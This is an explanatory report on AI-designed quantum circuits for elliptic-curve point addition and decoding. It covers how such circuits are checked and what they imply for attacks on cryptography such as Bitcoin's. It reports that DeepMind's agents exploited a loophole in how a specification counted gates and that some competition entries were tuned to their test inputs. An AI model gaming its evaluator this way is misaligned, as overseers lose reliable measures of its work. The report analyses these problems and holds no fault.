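The most unusual design, and the one with the strongest claim to novelty, is for modular inversion. To add the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) on an elliptic curve, a circuit first computes the slope of the line through them:

λ = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

The new point then has coordinates x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₂ − x₃) − y₂. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. The formulas contain one division, one squaring and one multiplication, and the division requires a modular inverse.

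*Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) called inversion "by far the most costly operation" in point addition. Circuits usually compute it with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers by repeated subtraction and halving. The 2017 circuit runs 2n rounds for n-bit numbers, or 512 rounds at 256 bits. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes roughly 256 Toffoli gates, so just one addition per round would take about 131,000 gates in total, and each round needs several such operations.

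The correct step in each round also depends on the numbers, so the circuit needs gates for every branch. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) describes a design that applies all four versions of a round, each with its own control.

### How the new circuit recovers earlier choices

Divsteps, the method that Claude chose, makes these decisions more cheaply. It works on an odd number f, a second number g and a small counter δ, which starts at 1 in the standard version. At the start, f is the modulus and g is the number to invert. Each step does one of three things:

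- **Halve:** if g is even, halve it and add 1 to δ.
- **Add:** if g is odd and δ is 0 or less, replace g with (g + f)/2 and add 1 to δ.
- **Swap:** if g is odd and δ is above 0, the old g becomes the new f, (g − f)/2 becomes the new g, and 1 − δ becomes the new δ.

The choice depends only on the last bit of g and the sign of δ. Many versions of Euclid's algorithm have to compare two long numbers instead, which takes far more gates. The table shows divsteps inverting 5 modulo 13.

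| Step | Choice | δ | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | Swap | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | Halve | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | Halve | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | Swap | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | Add | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | Halve | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | Swap | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A second pair of numbers starts at 0 and 1 and goes through the same changes modulo 13. Multiplying these numbers by 5 always gives f and g modulo 13. At the end, f is −1 and its partner is 5, so 5 × 5 = −1 modulo 13. The inverse of 5 is therefore −5, which equals 8 modulo 13. As a check, 5 × 8 = 40, which is 1 more than 3 × 13.

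The difficulty for a quantum circuit is running these steps backwards to clear its scratch space. After step 5, the circuit holds δ = 0, f = −1 and g = −2. Three different states lead there in a single step:

- δ = 1, f = 3, g = −1, by a swap
- δ = −1, f = −1, g = −3, by an addition
- δ = −1, f = −1, g = −4, by a halving

Which of these was the real one can't be determined from the three current values. The obvious solution is to record each choice as the circuit makes it. One bit per step, recording whether g was odd, is enough because the starting value of δ and the earlier bits determine the counter.

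For 256-bit numbers, Claude's circuit runs 533 rounds, so storing this record in full would take 533 qubits. To use it, the circuit would also need to hold the second pair of numbers, at 256 qubits each. That makes 1,045 qubits before any other workspace, 110 more than the 935 that Claude's whole circuit uses.

Some choices don't need to be recorded, because a circuit can work them out from the counter, δ, when needed. After step 3 in the example, δ is 2. A swap always leaves δ at 0 or below, and an addition leaves it at 1 or below, so the last step must have been a halving.

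This simple rule covers only some of the steps. Claude's algebraic relations make further use of the numbers the circuit still holds. 林, citing the design notes, writes that the circuit works out part of the record this way, but that this takes gates. The circuit therefore recovers the choices that take few gates to work out and stores the rest. Changing which choices it stores gives a range of circuits, some with fewer qubits and others with fewer gates.

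The team's specification described what the circuit had to compute, and Antipov credits Claude with proposing to recover the choices from current values. On that evidence, Claude chose the approach as well as carrying it out. This conclusion is weaker if the starting instructions mentioned divsteps or suggested avoiding a full record.

### A familiar method in the decoder

Claude also replaced Euclid's algorithm in the Reed–Solomon decoder, but there it used a method that coding specialists have known since the late 1960s.

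A decoder for these codes starts by calculating a list of check values, which are all 0 if the message has no errors. If there are errors, the list follows a rule that gives each value as a combination of a few earlier ones. The decoder finds the shortest such rule and uses it to locate the errors.

Euclid's algorithm finds the rule by repeatedly dividing polynomials. The number of divisions and the length of each one depend on the errors, so a quantum circuit has to allow for many different patterns of division. Berlekamp–Massey reads the check values one at a time. At each step, it uses its current rule to predict the next value and, if the prediction is wrong, corrects the rule by adding a scaled copy of an earlier version. The corrections depend on the data, but a list of 20 values always takes 20 steps of the same general form.

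*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), a paper from Google Quantum AI, identified Euclid's algorithm as the decoder's bottleneck and introduced new quantum circuits to run it more efficiently. Claude instead removed the bottleneck by changing the algorithm.

Claude then adapted the new decoder to save memory. Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the decoder almost never needs to store more than one exceptional intermediate value, so the circuit reserves little space for them.

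The decoder is good evidence that Claude can choose between known methods and adapt one to unusual constraints. It is weaker evidence of invention, since an engineer designing a decoder for an ordinary chip would probably consider both algorithms. The decoder also fits Anthropic's remark about familiar approaches. Here, a familiar approach happened to suit the problem better than the one specialists had been improving.

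### The open competition

AI-assisted designers had been working on point addition in public for months before the preprint appeared. According to Long and colleagues, more than 100 participants and their AI agents entered the ECDSA.Fail competition. The starting circuit used 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 Toffoli gates. Claude's 935-qubit circuit uses almost the same number of Toffoli gates but about a third as many qubits.

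Participants could build on each other's published code and learn from documented failures. An automatic evaluator tested each entry on 9,024 inputs, and the organisers accepted more than 400 improvements in the first eight weeks. A later entry reduced the lowest qubit count to 813.

In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) explain how the best entries worked. Like Schrottenloher's circuit, these entries record the decisions made in Euclid's algorithm, then replay them on another pair of numbers to do the division. In its basic form, the method stores two bits per round, one for whether the second number was odd and one for whether the two numbers were swapped. Inverting 5 modulo 13, for example, takes six active rounds, or 12 bits.

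A design called Jump-2 shortens the record by combining consecutive rounds into 261 larger steps and storing the decisions in base 5. If each step has five possible outcomes, three steps have 125 combinations, which fit into seven qubits because seven bits have 128 possible values. The 261 steps form 87 groups of three, so the record takes 609 qubits, compared with 783 if each step were stored separately in three qubits. Even the compressed record and two 256-bit numbers add up to 1,121 qubits, nearly all of the 1,151 in the competition's July winner.

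The ping-pong design keeps a longer record but uses simpler arithmetic. It keeps both numbers odd and updates them in a fixed order, so the circuit never has to compare them or conditionally swap them. Each ordinary round stores one bit to record whether the circuit added or subtracted. In a controlled comparison, ping-pong used 340,442 fewer gates than Jump-2 but needed 1,321 qubits instead of 1,150.

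Long and colleagues also repaired a version of the circuit that had failed on certain inputs. The repaired version uses 1,419 qubits and an average of 1.356 million gates, and a test of 100,000 inputs detected no failures. It is also designed for a point selected in superposition, which an efficient attack requires. Its qubit count multiplied by its average gate count is about 1.92 billion, roughly half the figure for Claude's 935-qubit circuit.

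This answers much of the reliability objection to comparing the competition's circuits with Claude's, although the two groups still count gates differently. Long and colleagues can also construct inputs that break the repaired circuit's limits, so their test does not prove that the circuit always works.

Human and AI contributions are harder to separate in the competition than in Claude's run. Long and colleagues write that "human research remained essential". Khattar, Gidney and colleagues had introduced the record-and-replay method, and the competition adopted it after Schrottenloher published a version for elliptic curves. Participants chose their own AI tools and budgets and kept many attempts private, so no one can tell from the public record how much the agents added.

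If Anthropic's account is right, Claude worked more independently than the AI tools in the competition did. But people in the competition had already produced new designs for the same operation with help from capable AI tools and a good evaluator, and some of those designs had lower combined resource use. Claude was therefore not the first AI system to contribute to better point-addition circuits.

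### Was the approach new?

Long and colleagues set a useful standard for the competition by distinguishing invention from rediscovery. An AI system can produce a design that is new to its users but already in the literature, or one that a conventional search would also have found.

By that standard, several parts of Claude's inversion circuit were not new. Bernstein and Yang had published divsteps seven years earlier, and the record-and-replay paper had already included working reversible circuits for their method, also called safegcd. Long and colleagues used these as reference circuits to check correctness, and said that they had not shown an advantage over an optimised reversible version. This is compatible with the preprint's description of divsteps as "previously impractical", since a circuit can work correctly and still need too many resources to be useful.

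Recovering an earlier value from current ones is an established technique too. Point addition itself provides an example. After the circuit has computed the new point, it can clear the slope by using another formula for it:

λ = (y₃ + y₂) / (x₂ − x₃)

The formula uses the new point's coordinates, so the circuit no longer needs the old ones. Long and colleagues credit this identity to Proos and Zalka, who published early quantum circuits for elliptic curves in 2003.

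The newest part of Claude's design appears to be the relations that recover divsteps choices, and the decision about which choices to recover and which to store. Gu and colleagues call the result a new reversible architecture. The competition gives that description some support. Its participants had studied inversion closely, and their main designs either compressed the record or made it easier to use, but they left a gap in the trade-off frontier that Claude's design largely closes.

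The gap is only moderate evidence of difficulty, because a circuit like Claude's would not have topped the competition's main ranking. Some entrants explored other trade-offs, but most had more reason to improve the leading design than to look for one in the middle.

The competition's code was also public before the preprint, and neither Antipov nor 林 says whether Claude could consult it. Access would have given the model tested arithmetic components and clearly shown it the existing trade-offs. Such access would not easily explain the main idea, because the leading competition circuits store their decisions.

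## How the circuits were checked, and how other researchers responded

A low gate count is of little use if the circuit gives wrong answers, and no existing quantum computer can run the larger circuits to check them. When a task had too many inputs to test them all, Gu's team relied on an evaluator that tests each circuit on a sample. Claude also proved part of the mathematics for one design.

By early December, five other groups had published work on AI-designed quantum circuits, and each had to decide how to check them. At least two of their papers cite the preprint. Most of this work was done in parallel with the preprint, not in response to it, but it helps show how far to trust a circuit that passes a test.

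### Testing, exact checking and proof

The simplest check is to run a circuit on some inputs and compare the results with known answers. If the inputs are a random sample, a pass puts a limit on how often the circuit can fail, but it doesn't show that the circuit always works. A fault that affects one input in a billion would almost certainly go unnoticed in 100,000 tests.

Exact verification settles whether a circuit is correct. For a small circuit, a computer can try every input. The earlier three-step example has inputs a, b and c and an output qubit r, which gives 16 combinations. Point addition over 256-bit numbers has around 2⁵¹² possible pairs of points, or more than 10¹⁵⁴, so trying them all is impractical. Some problems can be verified without trying every input, because a solution is valid exactly when it meets a list of conditions short enough to check in full.

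A formal proof covers every input at once. In the three-step example, the last gate turns the scratch qubit into ab ⊕ ab. Since x ⊕ x = 0 for any bit x, the qubit always ends at 0, and nobody needs to test each case. In Lean, as *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) explains, a component called the kernel checks a proof against an exact statement, using fixed rules of logic and the definitions and assumptions the writer has declared. The proof guarantees only that statement. If the writer forgets to require that the scratch qubits end clean, Lean will accept a proof about a circuit that leaves them dirty.

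### What the evaluator tests

林 reports that the public test code for point addition checks the coordinates of the new point, the phase (the sign attached to each bit string), and whether every temporary qubit has returned to 0. A circuit can produce the right coordinates but fail either of the other two checks, and it would then spoil the interference that the larger algorithm depends on, as the uncleared qubit t did in the earlier example.

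An ordinary computer can simulate these circuits because qubits that start as definite 0s and 1s stay that way. The evaluator tracks only 935 bits and a sign, whereas describing a general state of 935 qubits would take 2⁹³⁵ numbers.

Khattar and colleagues call circuits of this type "kickmix". These circuits may use gates that rearrange bit strings and gates that change only the phase. They may also measure or reset temporary qubits and operate on ordinary bits. They may not include a free-standing Hadamard gate, because it would turn a definite bit into a superposition.

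Measurement outcomes are random, and the measurement trick described earlier can leave a wrong minus sign behind. Google's simulator accounts for this by drawing a random bit for each measurement and flipping the sign if that bit is 1 and the measured qubit held a 1. If a circuit measures t, which holds ab, but omits the gate that corrects the sign, about half the test runs on inputs where ab is 1 will end with the wrong phase. The simulator does the same when a circuit resets a qubit that it should have cleared first. The test can therefore detect leftover entanglement without simulating a superposition.

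### When a sample is good enough

In a real algorithm, the input is a superposition of many bit strings. Quantum gates act on each part of a superposition separately, so a circuit that handles every bit string correctly, with the right phase and clean scratch space, also handles every superposition. This argument doesn't cover circuits that fail on a few inputs, which the preprint's rules allow.

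Khattar's team calculated how much those failures can change the output. Let ε be the probability that the circuit fails on an input drawn at random, with each input's probability equal to the square of its weight in the superposition. The part of the state on which the circuit fails has length √ε, because lengths are square roots of probabilities. The circuit replaces the correct output for that part with a wrong one of the same length, so the actual and ideal outputs differ by at most 2√ε. The failures therefore cannot shift the probability of any later measurement result by more than 2√ε.

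The pass mark for point addition is 20 failures in 100,000, or ε = 0.0002. This gives a bound of about 0.028, a shift of at most 2.8 percentage points per run. An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography uses the circuit repeatedly, so the errors build up. If nothing between the additions creates new superpositions, one can treat the whole chain as a single circuit. A chain of thirty additions, for example, would go wrong on at most about 0.6% of inputs, and the bound would rise to roughly 15 percentage points. That loss is noticeable, but an attacker could make up for it by running the program again.

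The argument holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones that the algorithm will use. The slope formula for point addition divides by x₁ − x₂, so it fails when both points have the same x-coordinate. Two random points almost never do, so a test on random samples would miss the fault. The fault becomes serious only when an algorithm often adds such points. Khattar and colleagues therefore say that researchers have to check this for each application, and they specify a separate input distribution for each of their benchmarks.

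A second danger is that a search will fit the circuit to the test. If the inputs were fixed, a program could store the answers. Google's verifier avoids this by generating the inputs from a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the submitted circuit, so any change to the circuit produces a new set of inputs.

An entrant could still keep adding gates that do nothing until an easy set of test inputs came up. A circuit that fails on 0.05% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests, the number used in the ECDSA.Fail competition, about once in 91 attempts, which an automated search can manage easily. For its own contest, Google also mixes a secret value into the hash, so entrants can't predict the inputs.

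Neither 林 nor Antipov reports whether the preprint's evaluator has similar protection. Even if it does, a circuit with a true failure rate of 0.03%, 1.5 times the intended limit, would still have about a 3.5% chance of passing. A search that submitted dozens of variants near the limit could easily get one through.

Google sets a much stricter standard, under which a circuit that fails more often than the stated limit has less than a one in 10³⁸ chance of passing. By that standard, 102,400 tests without a failure show that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. With 20 failures in 100,000 tests, the limit is about 0.15%, so the preprint's 0.02% is better read as an estimate of the failure rate than as an upper limit. An error of this size wouldn't change the gate or qubit counts, but it would matter to anyone planning to run the circuit many times.

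### The 19 reserved qubits

The Reed–Solomon decoder saves qubits by allowing rare failures. It reserves 19 qubits, enough for one exceptional value, while the worst case needs hundreds. Antipov reports that Claude settled on this after 403 million simulations, and that about one run in 10,000 fails.

At that rate, 403 million simulations would contain about 40,000 failures. A count that size typically varies by about 200 either way by chance, so the simulations give the failure rate to within about 1% of its value. A sample of 100,000 would have contained about ten failures, and chance could easily have made it five or fifteen. Claude needed a very large sample because it was measuring the rate of a rare failure, which takes far more runs than finding a common bug.

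The figure of one run in 10,000 applies to decoding a single definite message. In the quantum algorithm, the decoder receives many messages in superposition. Those that need more room make up about a ten-thousandth of the total weight, and the decoder handles the rest correctly. By Google's bound, the failures can shift the probabilities of later measurements by at most two percentage points.

That estimate depends on whether Claude simulated errors in the proportions the algorithm would produce, which Antipov doesn't make clear. He also doesn't say whether the simulations ran the full circuit or only the decoding method. Simulating only the method would be enough to show how much storage it needs but wouldn't reveal a misplaced gate, so the evaluator still has to test the finished circuit.

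More simulations could not guarantee that the circuit works for every input, because some inputs need hundreds of qubits and the circuit gets them wrong every time. Whether the saving in qubits is worthwhile depends on the application. Someone who needed a lower failure rate could reserve space for a second exceptional value, which would presumably take about 19 more qubits.

### The part that Claude proved

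Claude also proved in Lean the formula for recovering earlier divsteps choices, which belongs to a different task, modular inversion. Claude's first rules had worked only on small examples. A few easy tests can miss this kind of mistake, but a proof rules it out.

The recovery formula is worth proving because the circuit depends on it throughout the calculation. A mistake in it would leave scratch qubits dirty or undo the wrong step. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, so the list of gates could still implement it incorrectly.

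The circuit also deliberately departs from the proof by stopping before the proven worst-case number of rounds. The sampled test provides the evidence that the resulting failures are rare enough. Support for the point addition circuit is therefore part proof and part testing. As far as Antipov reports, the 19-qubit saving in the decoder has been checked only by simulation.

### Google's competition

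Khattar and Gu appear to have worked in parallel. Khattar's paper is dated 22 October, a week after the preprint became public. Its introduction traces the testing method to a paper that Google published in March 2026 on attacks against elliptic curves, and doesn't mention Gu's work. Google had also already built the software, the reference circuits and the rules for a contest.

The contest, on the data-science site Kaggle, has a $150,000 prize pool and three benchmarks. Entrants design circuits for the inverse square root used in fusion simulations, for Reed–Solomon decoding, and for the lookup tables and rotations used in chemistry. All three overlap with the preprint's tasks. Checking a circuit is fast enough for an AI agent to try many designs. Google's software builds a decoding circuit with 86 million gates in under five seconds and runs 102,400 tests on it in 150 seconds, using one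 processor core.

Khattar and colleagues report that their AI agents had already found significant improvements over the published baselines. They have withheld the circuits until the contest ends, but published a hash of each of their best runs so that they can't quietly swap in a better one later. Once public, the circuits could provide the outside comparison that coverage of the preprint lacked. For now, Google's results give some support to the idea that AI search can find large savings in such tasks, and they also fit the suspicion that some older baselines were easy to beat. They don't confirm any particular circuit from the preprint.

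### Phasecraft's case for exact checks

The clearest description of the preprint by outside researchers is in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026), a paper from the quantum software company Phasecraft. In a short paragraph on concurrent work, Crichigno and Flammia say that the preprint and Google's paper appeared while they were writing. They summarise Gu's framework, including the independent evaluator and the savings in seven of eight tasks, and say that both papers share their premise that "classical verifiability makes agent-driven circuit design trustworthy". They say their own method differs in that it includes building and validating the evaluator.

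The citation summarizes the preprint fairly and doesn't criticize it directly. Elsewhere in the paper, Crichigno and Flammia insist on exact checks "because sampled checks are exploited", a general argument that bears on the preprint. They cite ECDSA.Fail, where some approximate circuits were tuned to the inputs used to test them.

In their method, an AI agent and a researcher build the evaluator before any search begins. The evaluator must give the right answer on a solved case, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. The researchers then freeze it. Every score carries a hash of the evaluator, so any later change invalidates all earlier scores.

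They tried this on three problems:

- **Encoding electrons in qubits.** On a lattice with 225 sites, the agents reduced the total number of qubit operations in the encoded problem by 37% compared with a standard encoding. A valid encoding assigns 450 strings of operations, and every pair must change sign when their order is reversed. That makes 101,025 pairs, which a computer can check completely.
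- **Moving data around a chip.** On a grid of 64 qubits, the agents used 73% fewer SWAP operations than a standard method. The verifier replays the schedule step by step.
- **Building circuits from two-qubit gates.** For eight qubits, the agents saved up to 66% of the gates. The verifier tries all 256 inputs.

Validation found mistakes in the evaluators. The first evaluator for the encoding problem omitted terms from the physics. A first draft for the circuit-building problem compared the phases but not the bits, so a circuit could have skipped its uncomputation and passed with half the resources it should have needed. The preprint's evaluator checks for this sort of omission, but Phasecraft's experience shows how easily a small gap in an evaluator could produce a large, false improvement.

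Point addition doesn't fit Phasecraft's rules, because nobody can test every input and the preprint's circuit is deliberately wrong on some of them. A strict demand for exact checks would rule out savings like the 19-qubit one. Google's approach seems more suitable, provided the test inputs are unpredictable and the sample is large. Phasecraft's advice on testing the evaluator applies to both. Phasecraft's agents also ran on Claude models, so the two projects are less independent as evidence about AI systems in general than they might appear.

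Some circuits that create superpositions can also be checked exactly. Lahiri and Marquardt (2026), in *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, had a language model design circuits for error-corrected qubits, using only gates whose effects fit in a compact table. Their verifier tests every combination of hardware faults up to the number the code can correct. For a code that corrects two errors, it tests all single faults and all pairs. This work deals with faults in physical qubits, which the preprint's counts leave out.

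### DeepMind's proofs

Google DeepMind's paper of 17 November went furthest towards formal proof. Shirobokov and colleagues write a specification in Lean that states what a program must do and leaves gaps for the program, its resource counts and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill in the gaps, sharing results through a wiki and criticising one another's ideas in scheduled conferences. A separate verifier confirms that the agents haven't changed the specification or added convenient assumptions. The proofs cover the complete program and its resource counts, unlike Claude's proof for divsteps.

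The table gives the main results. Cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | over 108 million | 370,000 | over 290-fold |
| Energy absorption in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

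Formal proof accounts for little of the 290-fold reduction. In the first stage, the agents designed kickmix circuits and checked them with ordinary tests, much as Claude did. This lowered the resource requirement to 415,000, a reduction of at least 260-fold. Proof then allowed the agents to use gates that the tests couldn't handle, which lowered it by another 11%. The baseline dates from 2018, so the 290-fold figure is open to the same doubts as the largest reductions in the preprint.

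Proof mattered much more for the other three tasks. The fusion circuit uses 4,338 qubits and creates superpositions throughout, so no ordinary computer could test it. The reductions are smaller, but they apply to whole simulations, whereas the preprint's tasks are pieces of larger algorithms. DeepMind's public announcement, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), puts these applications first.

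The agents also found loopholes in the specifications. In one case they exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit, and people had to rewrite the specification. A specification can also be too strict. The one for the light-driven reaction requires correct results even for states that can't occur in nature, which may have prevented some savings. Lean can handle a specification that permits rare failures, but someone then has to prove how rare they are, and sampling is usually much easier than a proof.

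DeepMind's main reference list doesn't include the October preprint. The researchers write that testing has limited earlier AI searches to circuits that a classical computer can simulate, and they cite Google's March paper and Phasecraft. The limitation also applies to Gu's method, but DeepMind wasn't referring to it.

### A citation from NVIDIA

The other clear citation came from NVIDIA in late November. In *Reducing T gates in product formulas with agent loops*, Mantilla Calderón, Gonthier and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve product formulas, which simulate a molecule's behaviour through a long series of small rotations. The model searched for one set of rules that would work across 115 descriptions of small molecules. The best set reduced the estimated number of T gates by a median of 85%.

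These circuits create superpositions, so the kickmix shortcut doesn't work. The researchers instead simulated the full quantum state and compared the resulting energy with the exact answer. They also tried the rules on 76 larger cases with 18 to 22 qubits, and all 76 met the required accuracy. At 22 qubits, the simulation has to track about four million numbers, and each extra qubit doubles the total. The team says its tests don't guarantee accuracy in every case, and that larger systems would need proven limits on the error.

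Mantilla Calderón and colleagues cite the preprint twice, first as an example of AI agents improving quantum circuits by proposing and scoring designs. The second citation groups it with work on quantum simulation that "has been limited to individual molecular species", which they contrast with their own shared rules. This comment is about scope and doesn't question whether Claude's circuits are correct. It also fits the preprint poorly, since point addition and the two decoders don't involve molecules. NVIDIA's search started from an older product formula and didn't use any of Claude's circuits, so its results neither replicate the preprint nor count against it.

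## Whether the work brings broken encryption closer

According to Antipov's headline, Claude cut the cost of breaking cryptography 17-fold. Breaking a cryptosystem means recovering real keys at an affordable cost. A resource estimate is only a calculation of the machine and time an attack would need, and it can fall substantially while the attack remains infeasible. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) similarly distinguishes a mathematical breakthrough from a cryptographic break.

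By that definition, the October work did not break any encryption. Nobody recovered a key, and no existing machine could run the attack. The early articles mostly left readers to work this out. Antipov and 林 came closest to saying so, in their caveats about hardware, but neither stated plainly that encryption was intact.

The plain statements about the threat to encryption came about six weeks later and concerned Anthropic's papers on lattices, a different kind of mathematics, so they can't be quoted as verdicts on the circuits. On 1 December, Ryan (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, for the security firm Trail of Bits, that "no practical attack exists". The same day, Martin (2026) reported "no immediate threat to existing cryptography" in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

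### From one point addition to a private key

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number m. The public key is the point Q = mP, where P is a standard public point on the curve and mP is the sum of m copies of P. Computing Q from m is easy. Recovering m from Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and for a 256-bit curve the best general method on ordinary computers takes around 2¹²⁸ steps.

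Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, solves the problem by finding different combinations of P and Q that give the same point. On a toy curve where seven copies of P add up to zero, if the secret m is 3, then Q = 3P and 5P + Q = 8P = P. An attacker who knows only that 5P + Q = P can solve 5 + m = 1, in arithmetic that wraps round at 7, to get m = 3. A real curve has far too many combinations to search. The quantum computer evaluates aP + bQ on a superposition of all pairs (a, b), then uses interference to extract the pattern in which results repeat. Ordinary arithmetic turns that pattern into m.

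Nearly all of the attack's computation goes into aP + bQ. For a 256-bit curve, a and b together have about 512 bits, and the textbook method does one point addition for each bit. Recent designs group the bits into windows. With 16-bit windows, the circuit looks up one of 65,536 precomputed points and adds it in one step, so 512 bits take 32 additions. Claude's 935-qubit circuit uses about 4 million Toffoli gates per addition, so the whole attack would need roughly 128 million, not counting the table lookups.

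Luo and colleagues collected published totals for Schrottenloher's two circuits, which can be used to check this. The circuits differ by 0.53 million gates per addition, and the full attacks built from them differ by about 15 million, which implies 28 additions. Lookups and other steps account for the remaining gates, about 200,000 per addition. On the same assumptions, an attack using Claude's circuit would take about 118 million gates, or about 135 million with 32 additions. It might also need slightly more qubits, because the attack has to select one of the points in superposition.

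### The headline, tested on a whole attack

Google had already published an estimate for the same attack in March. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. They treated point addition as the main bottleneck and derived the total from it in much the same way.

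| Full attack on secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 1.98 billion | 1,650 |
| Claude's circuit, as estimated above | 935 | 118–135 million | 110–126 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 108 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 102 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 72 million | 86 |
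| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 58 million | 83 |

A whole attack using Claude's design needs 15 to 17 times fewer gates than one using Luo's. But an attacker would choose the best design available, and Google's circuits from seven months earlier need fewer gates than Claude's, so the number of gates needed to break this kind of cryptography did not fall 17-fold in October. On the combined measure, Schrottenloher's two designs and Google's low-gate version need the fewest resources of any in the table.

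Claude's circuit greatly reduces the number of gates needed for an attack by machines with fewer than about 1,100 logical qubits. Before Luo's paper, the published design with the fewest qubits, by Chevignard and colleagues, needed 1,098 qubits and nearly 300 billion gates. Claude's needs fewer qubits and more than 2,000 times fewer gates, although part of this improvement had already come from Luo's paper and the open competition.

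How much sooner an attack could happen depends on how long hardware builders take to get from 935 logical qubits to about 1,200, the step that Claude's circuit avoids. Babbush and colleagues do not expect "meaningful scaling challenges" between 1,200 logical qubits and 1,450. If they are right, the slightly larger step from 935 to 1,200 probably wouldn't delay an attacker for long either.

### What error correction adds

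Google's estimate is fewer than half a million physical qubits. It assumes a superconducting chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. The total works out to roughly 350 to 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, including all overhead.

The running time follows from the gate count. After certain measurements, the control system has to work out the result before the next step can start. Google allows 10 microseconds for this plus 50% overhead, or 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23, while an attack with Claude's circuit would take 30 to 34 minutes. If physical qubits fell in proportion to logical ones, the attack would need somewhat under 400,000 of them. This qubit figure is rough because a longer run also needs slightly better protection against errors.

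An attacker can do about half of the calculation before knowing which key to attack, because that half depends only on the curve. With that half done, Google's machine could recover a key 9 to 12 minutes after the attacker sees it, while Claude's circuit would need 15 to 17 minutes.

Those few minutes matter for Bitcoin, where the network records a new block of transactions about every 10 minutes. Spending bitcoin from a standard address reveals a public key. An attacker who can recover the private key before the network records the payment can forge a competing one, which Babbush and colleagues call an on-spend attack. An at-rest attack targets keys that have been public for a long time, so the attacker can take days. Claude's circuit suits at-rest attacks better because it uses fewer qubits but takes longer to run.

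Machines made from neutral atoms or trapped ions are about 100 to 1,000 times slower per operation than superconducting ones. If the whole attack slowed by the same ratio, a 30-minute attack would take between two days and three weeks. To match a superconducting machine's speed, a slower machine would need around 2.5 million physical qubits just to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use up, while the superconducting machine needs about 25,000. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect the earliest attacks to be at-rest ones if the first capable machines use atoms or ions.

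Better error correction could also change the estimate by more than Claude's circuit does. Google's paper discusses newer codes that might cut the physical qubits about fivefold, to around 100,000, while Claude's circuit cuts the logical qubits by 22%, from 1,200 to 935. The codes require connections between distant qubits that nobody has yet demonstrated on such chips, and Google considers the larger, simpler machine more feasible.

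### Bitcoin and the other systems at risk

Elliptic curves protect many systems besides cryptocurrency. Babbush and colleagues list secure web traffic, remote logins, encrypted messaging, electronic passports, software updates and the records that direct internet users to the right address. Luo and colleagues name web security, remote logins and Bitcoin. Not all of these systems use Bitcoin's curve, but Shor's algorithm works on the others too, and Google gives its qubit formula for curves of this general type.

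Bitcoin uses elliptic curves for signatures, which prove that the owner of some coins has approved a payment, so an attack on it would not, strictly speaking, break any encryption. A thief with the private key could sign payments as the owner, and no bank could reverse them. Mining would be safe from these attacks, and many addresses hide the public key behind a hash until the owner first spends from them.

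Older coins are more exposed because about 1.7 million bitcoin are locked by scripts that publish the key outright. The total in dormant, vulnerable addresses may be as high as 2.3 million. If the owners have died or lost their keys, nobody can move the coins to a safer system. Google's researchers value the coins at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and discuss whether the Bitcoin community should destroy them or governments should regulate their recovery as a kind of salvage.

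Neither the preprint's abstract nor the opening summary of Anthropic's post names any of these systems. Babbush and colleagues criticise their own field for this habit, writing that researchers gain prestige from refining quantum attacks but often treat discussion of the consequences as taboo.

The Google researchers also withheld their circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets anyone confirm that Google holds a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. They argued that the field should stop publishing the details of better attacks but keep publishing the totals, because defenders who overestimate an attack's difficulty may put off replacing their systems. Gu and colleagues followed the older practice and released their circuits with the code.

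By October there was little left to keep secret. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, explained on his blog *Algorithmic Assertions* that secrecy was hard to maintain because elliptic-curve circuits are made of the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum programs. Four months before the March paper, his team had published a better way to multiply in a paper on decoded quantum interferometry, the optimisation algorithm behind the preprint's decoder tasks. Anyone who combined the two papers could work out what Google was hiding. Schrottenloher's public design was slightly better than Google's by June, and participants in the open competition improved on both.

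The same overlap makes it hard to separate attack research from harmless research. A team designing better circuits for chemistry or optimisation will tend to produce components that also help an attacker, even if none of its tasks involve point addition.

### Two further estimates

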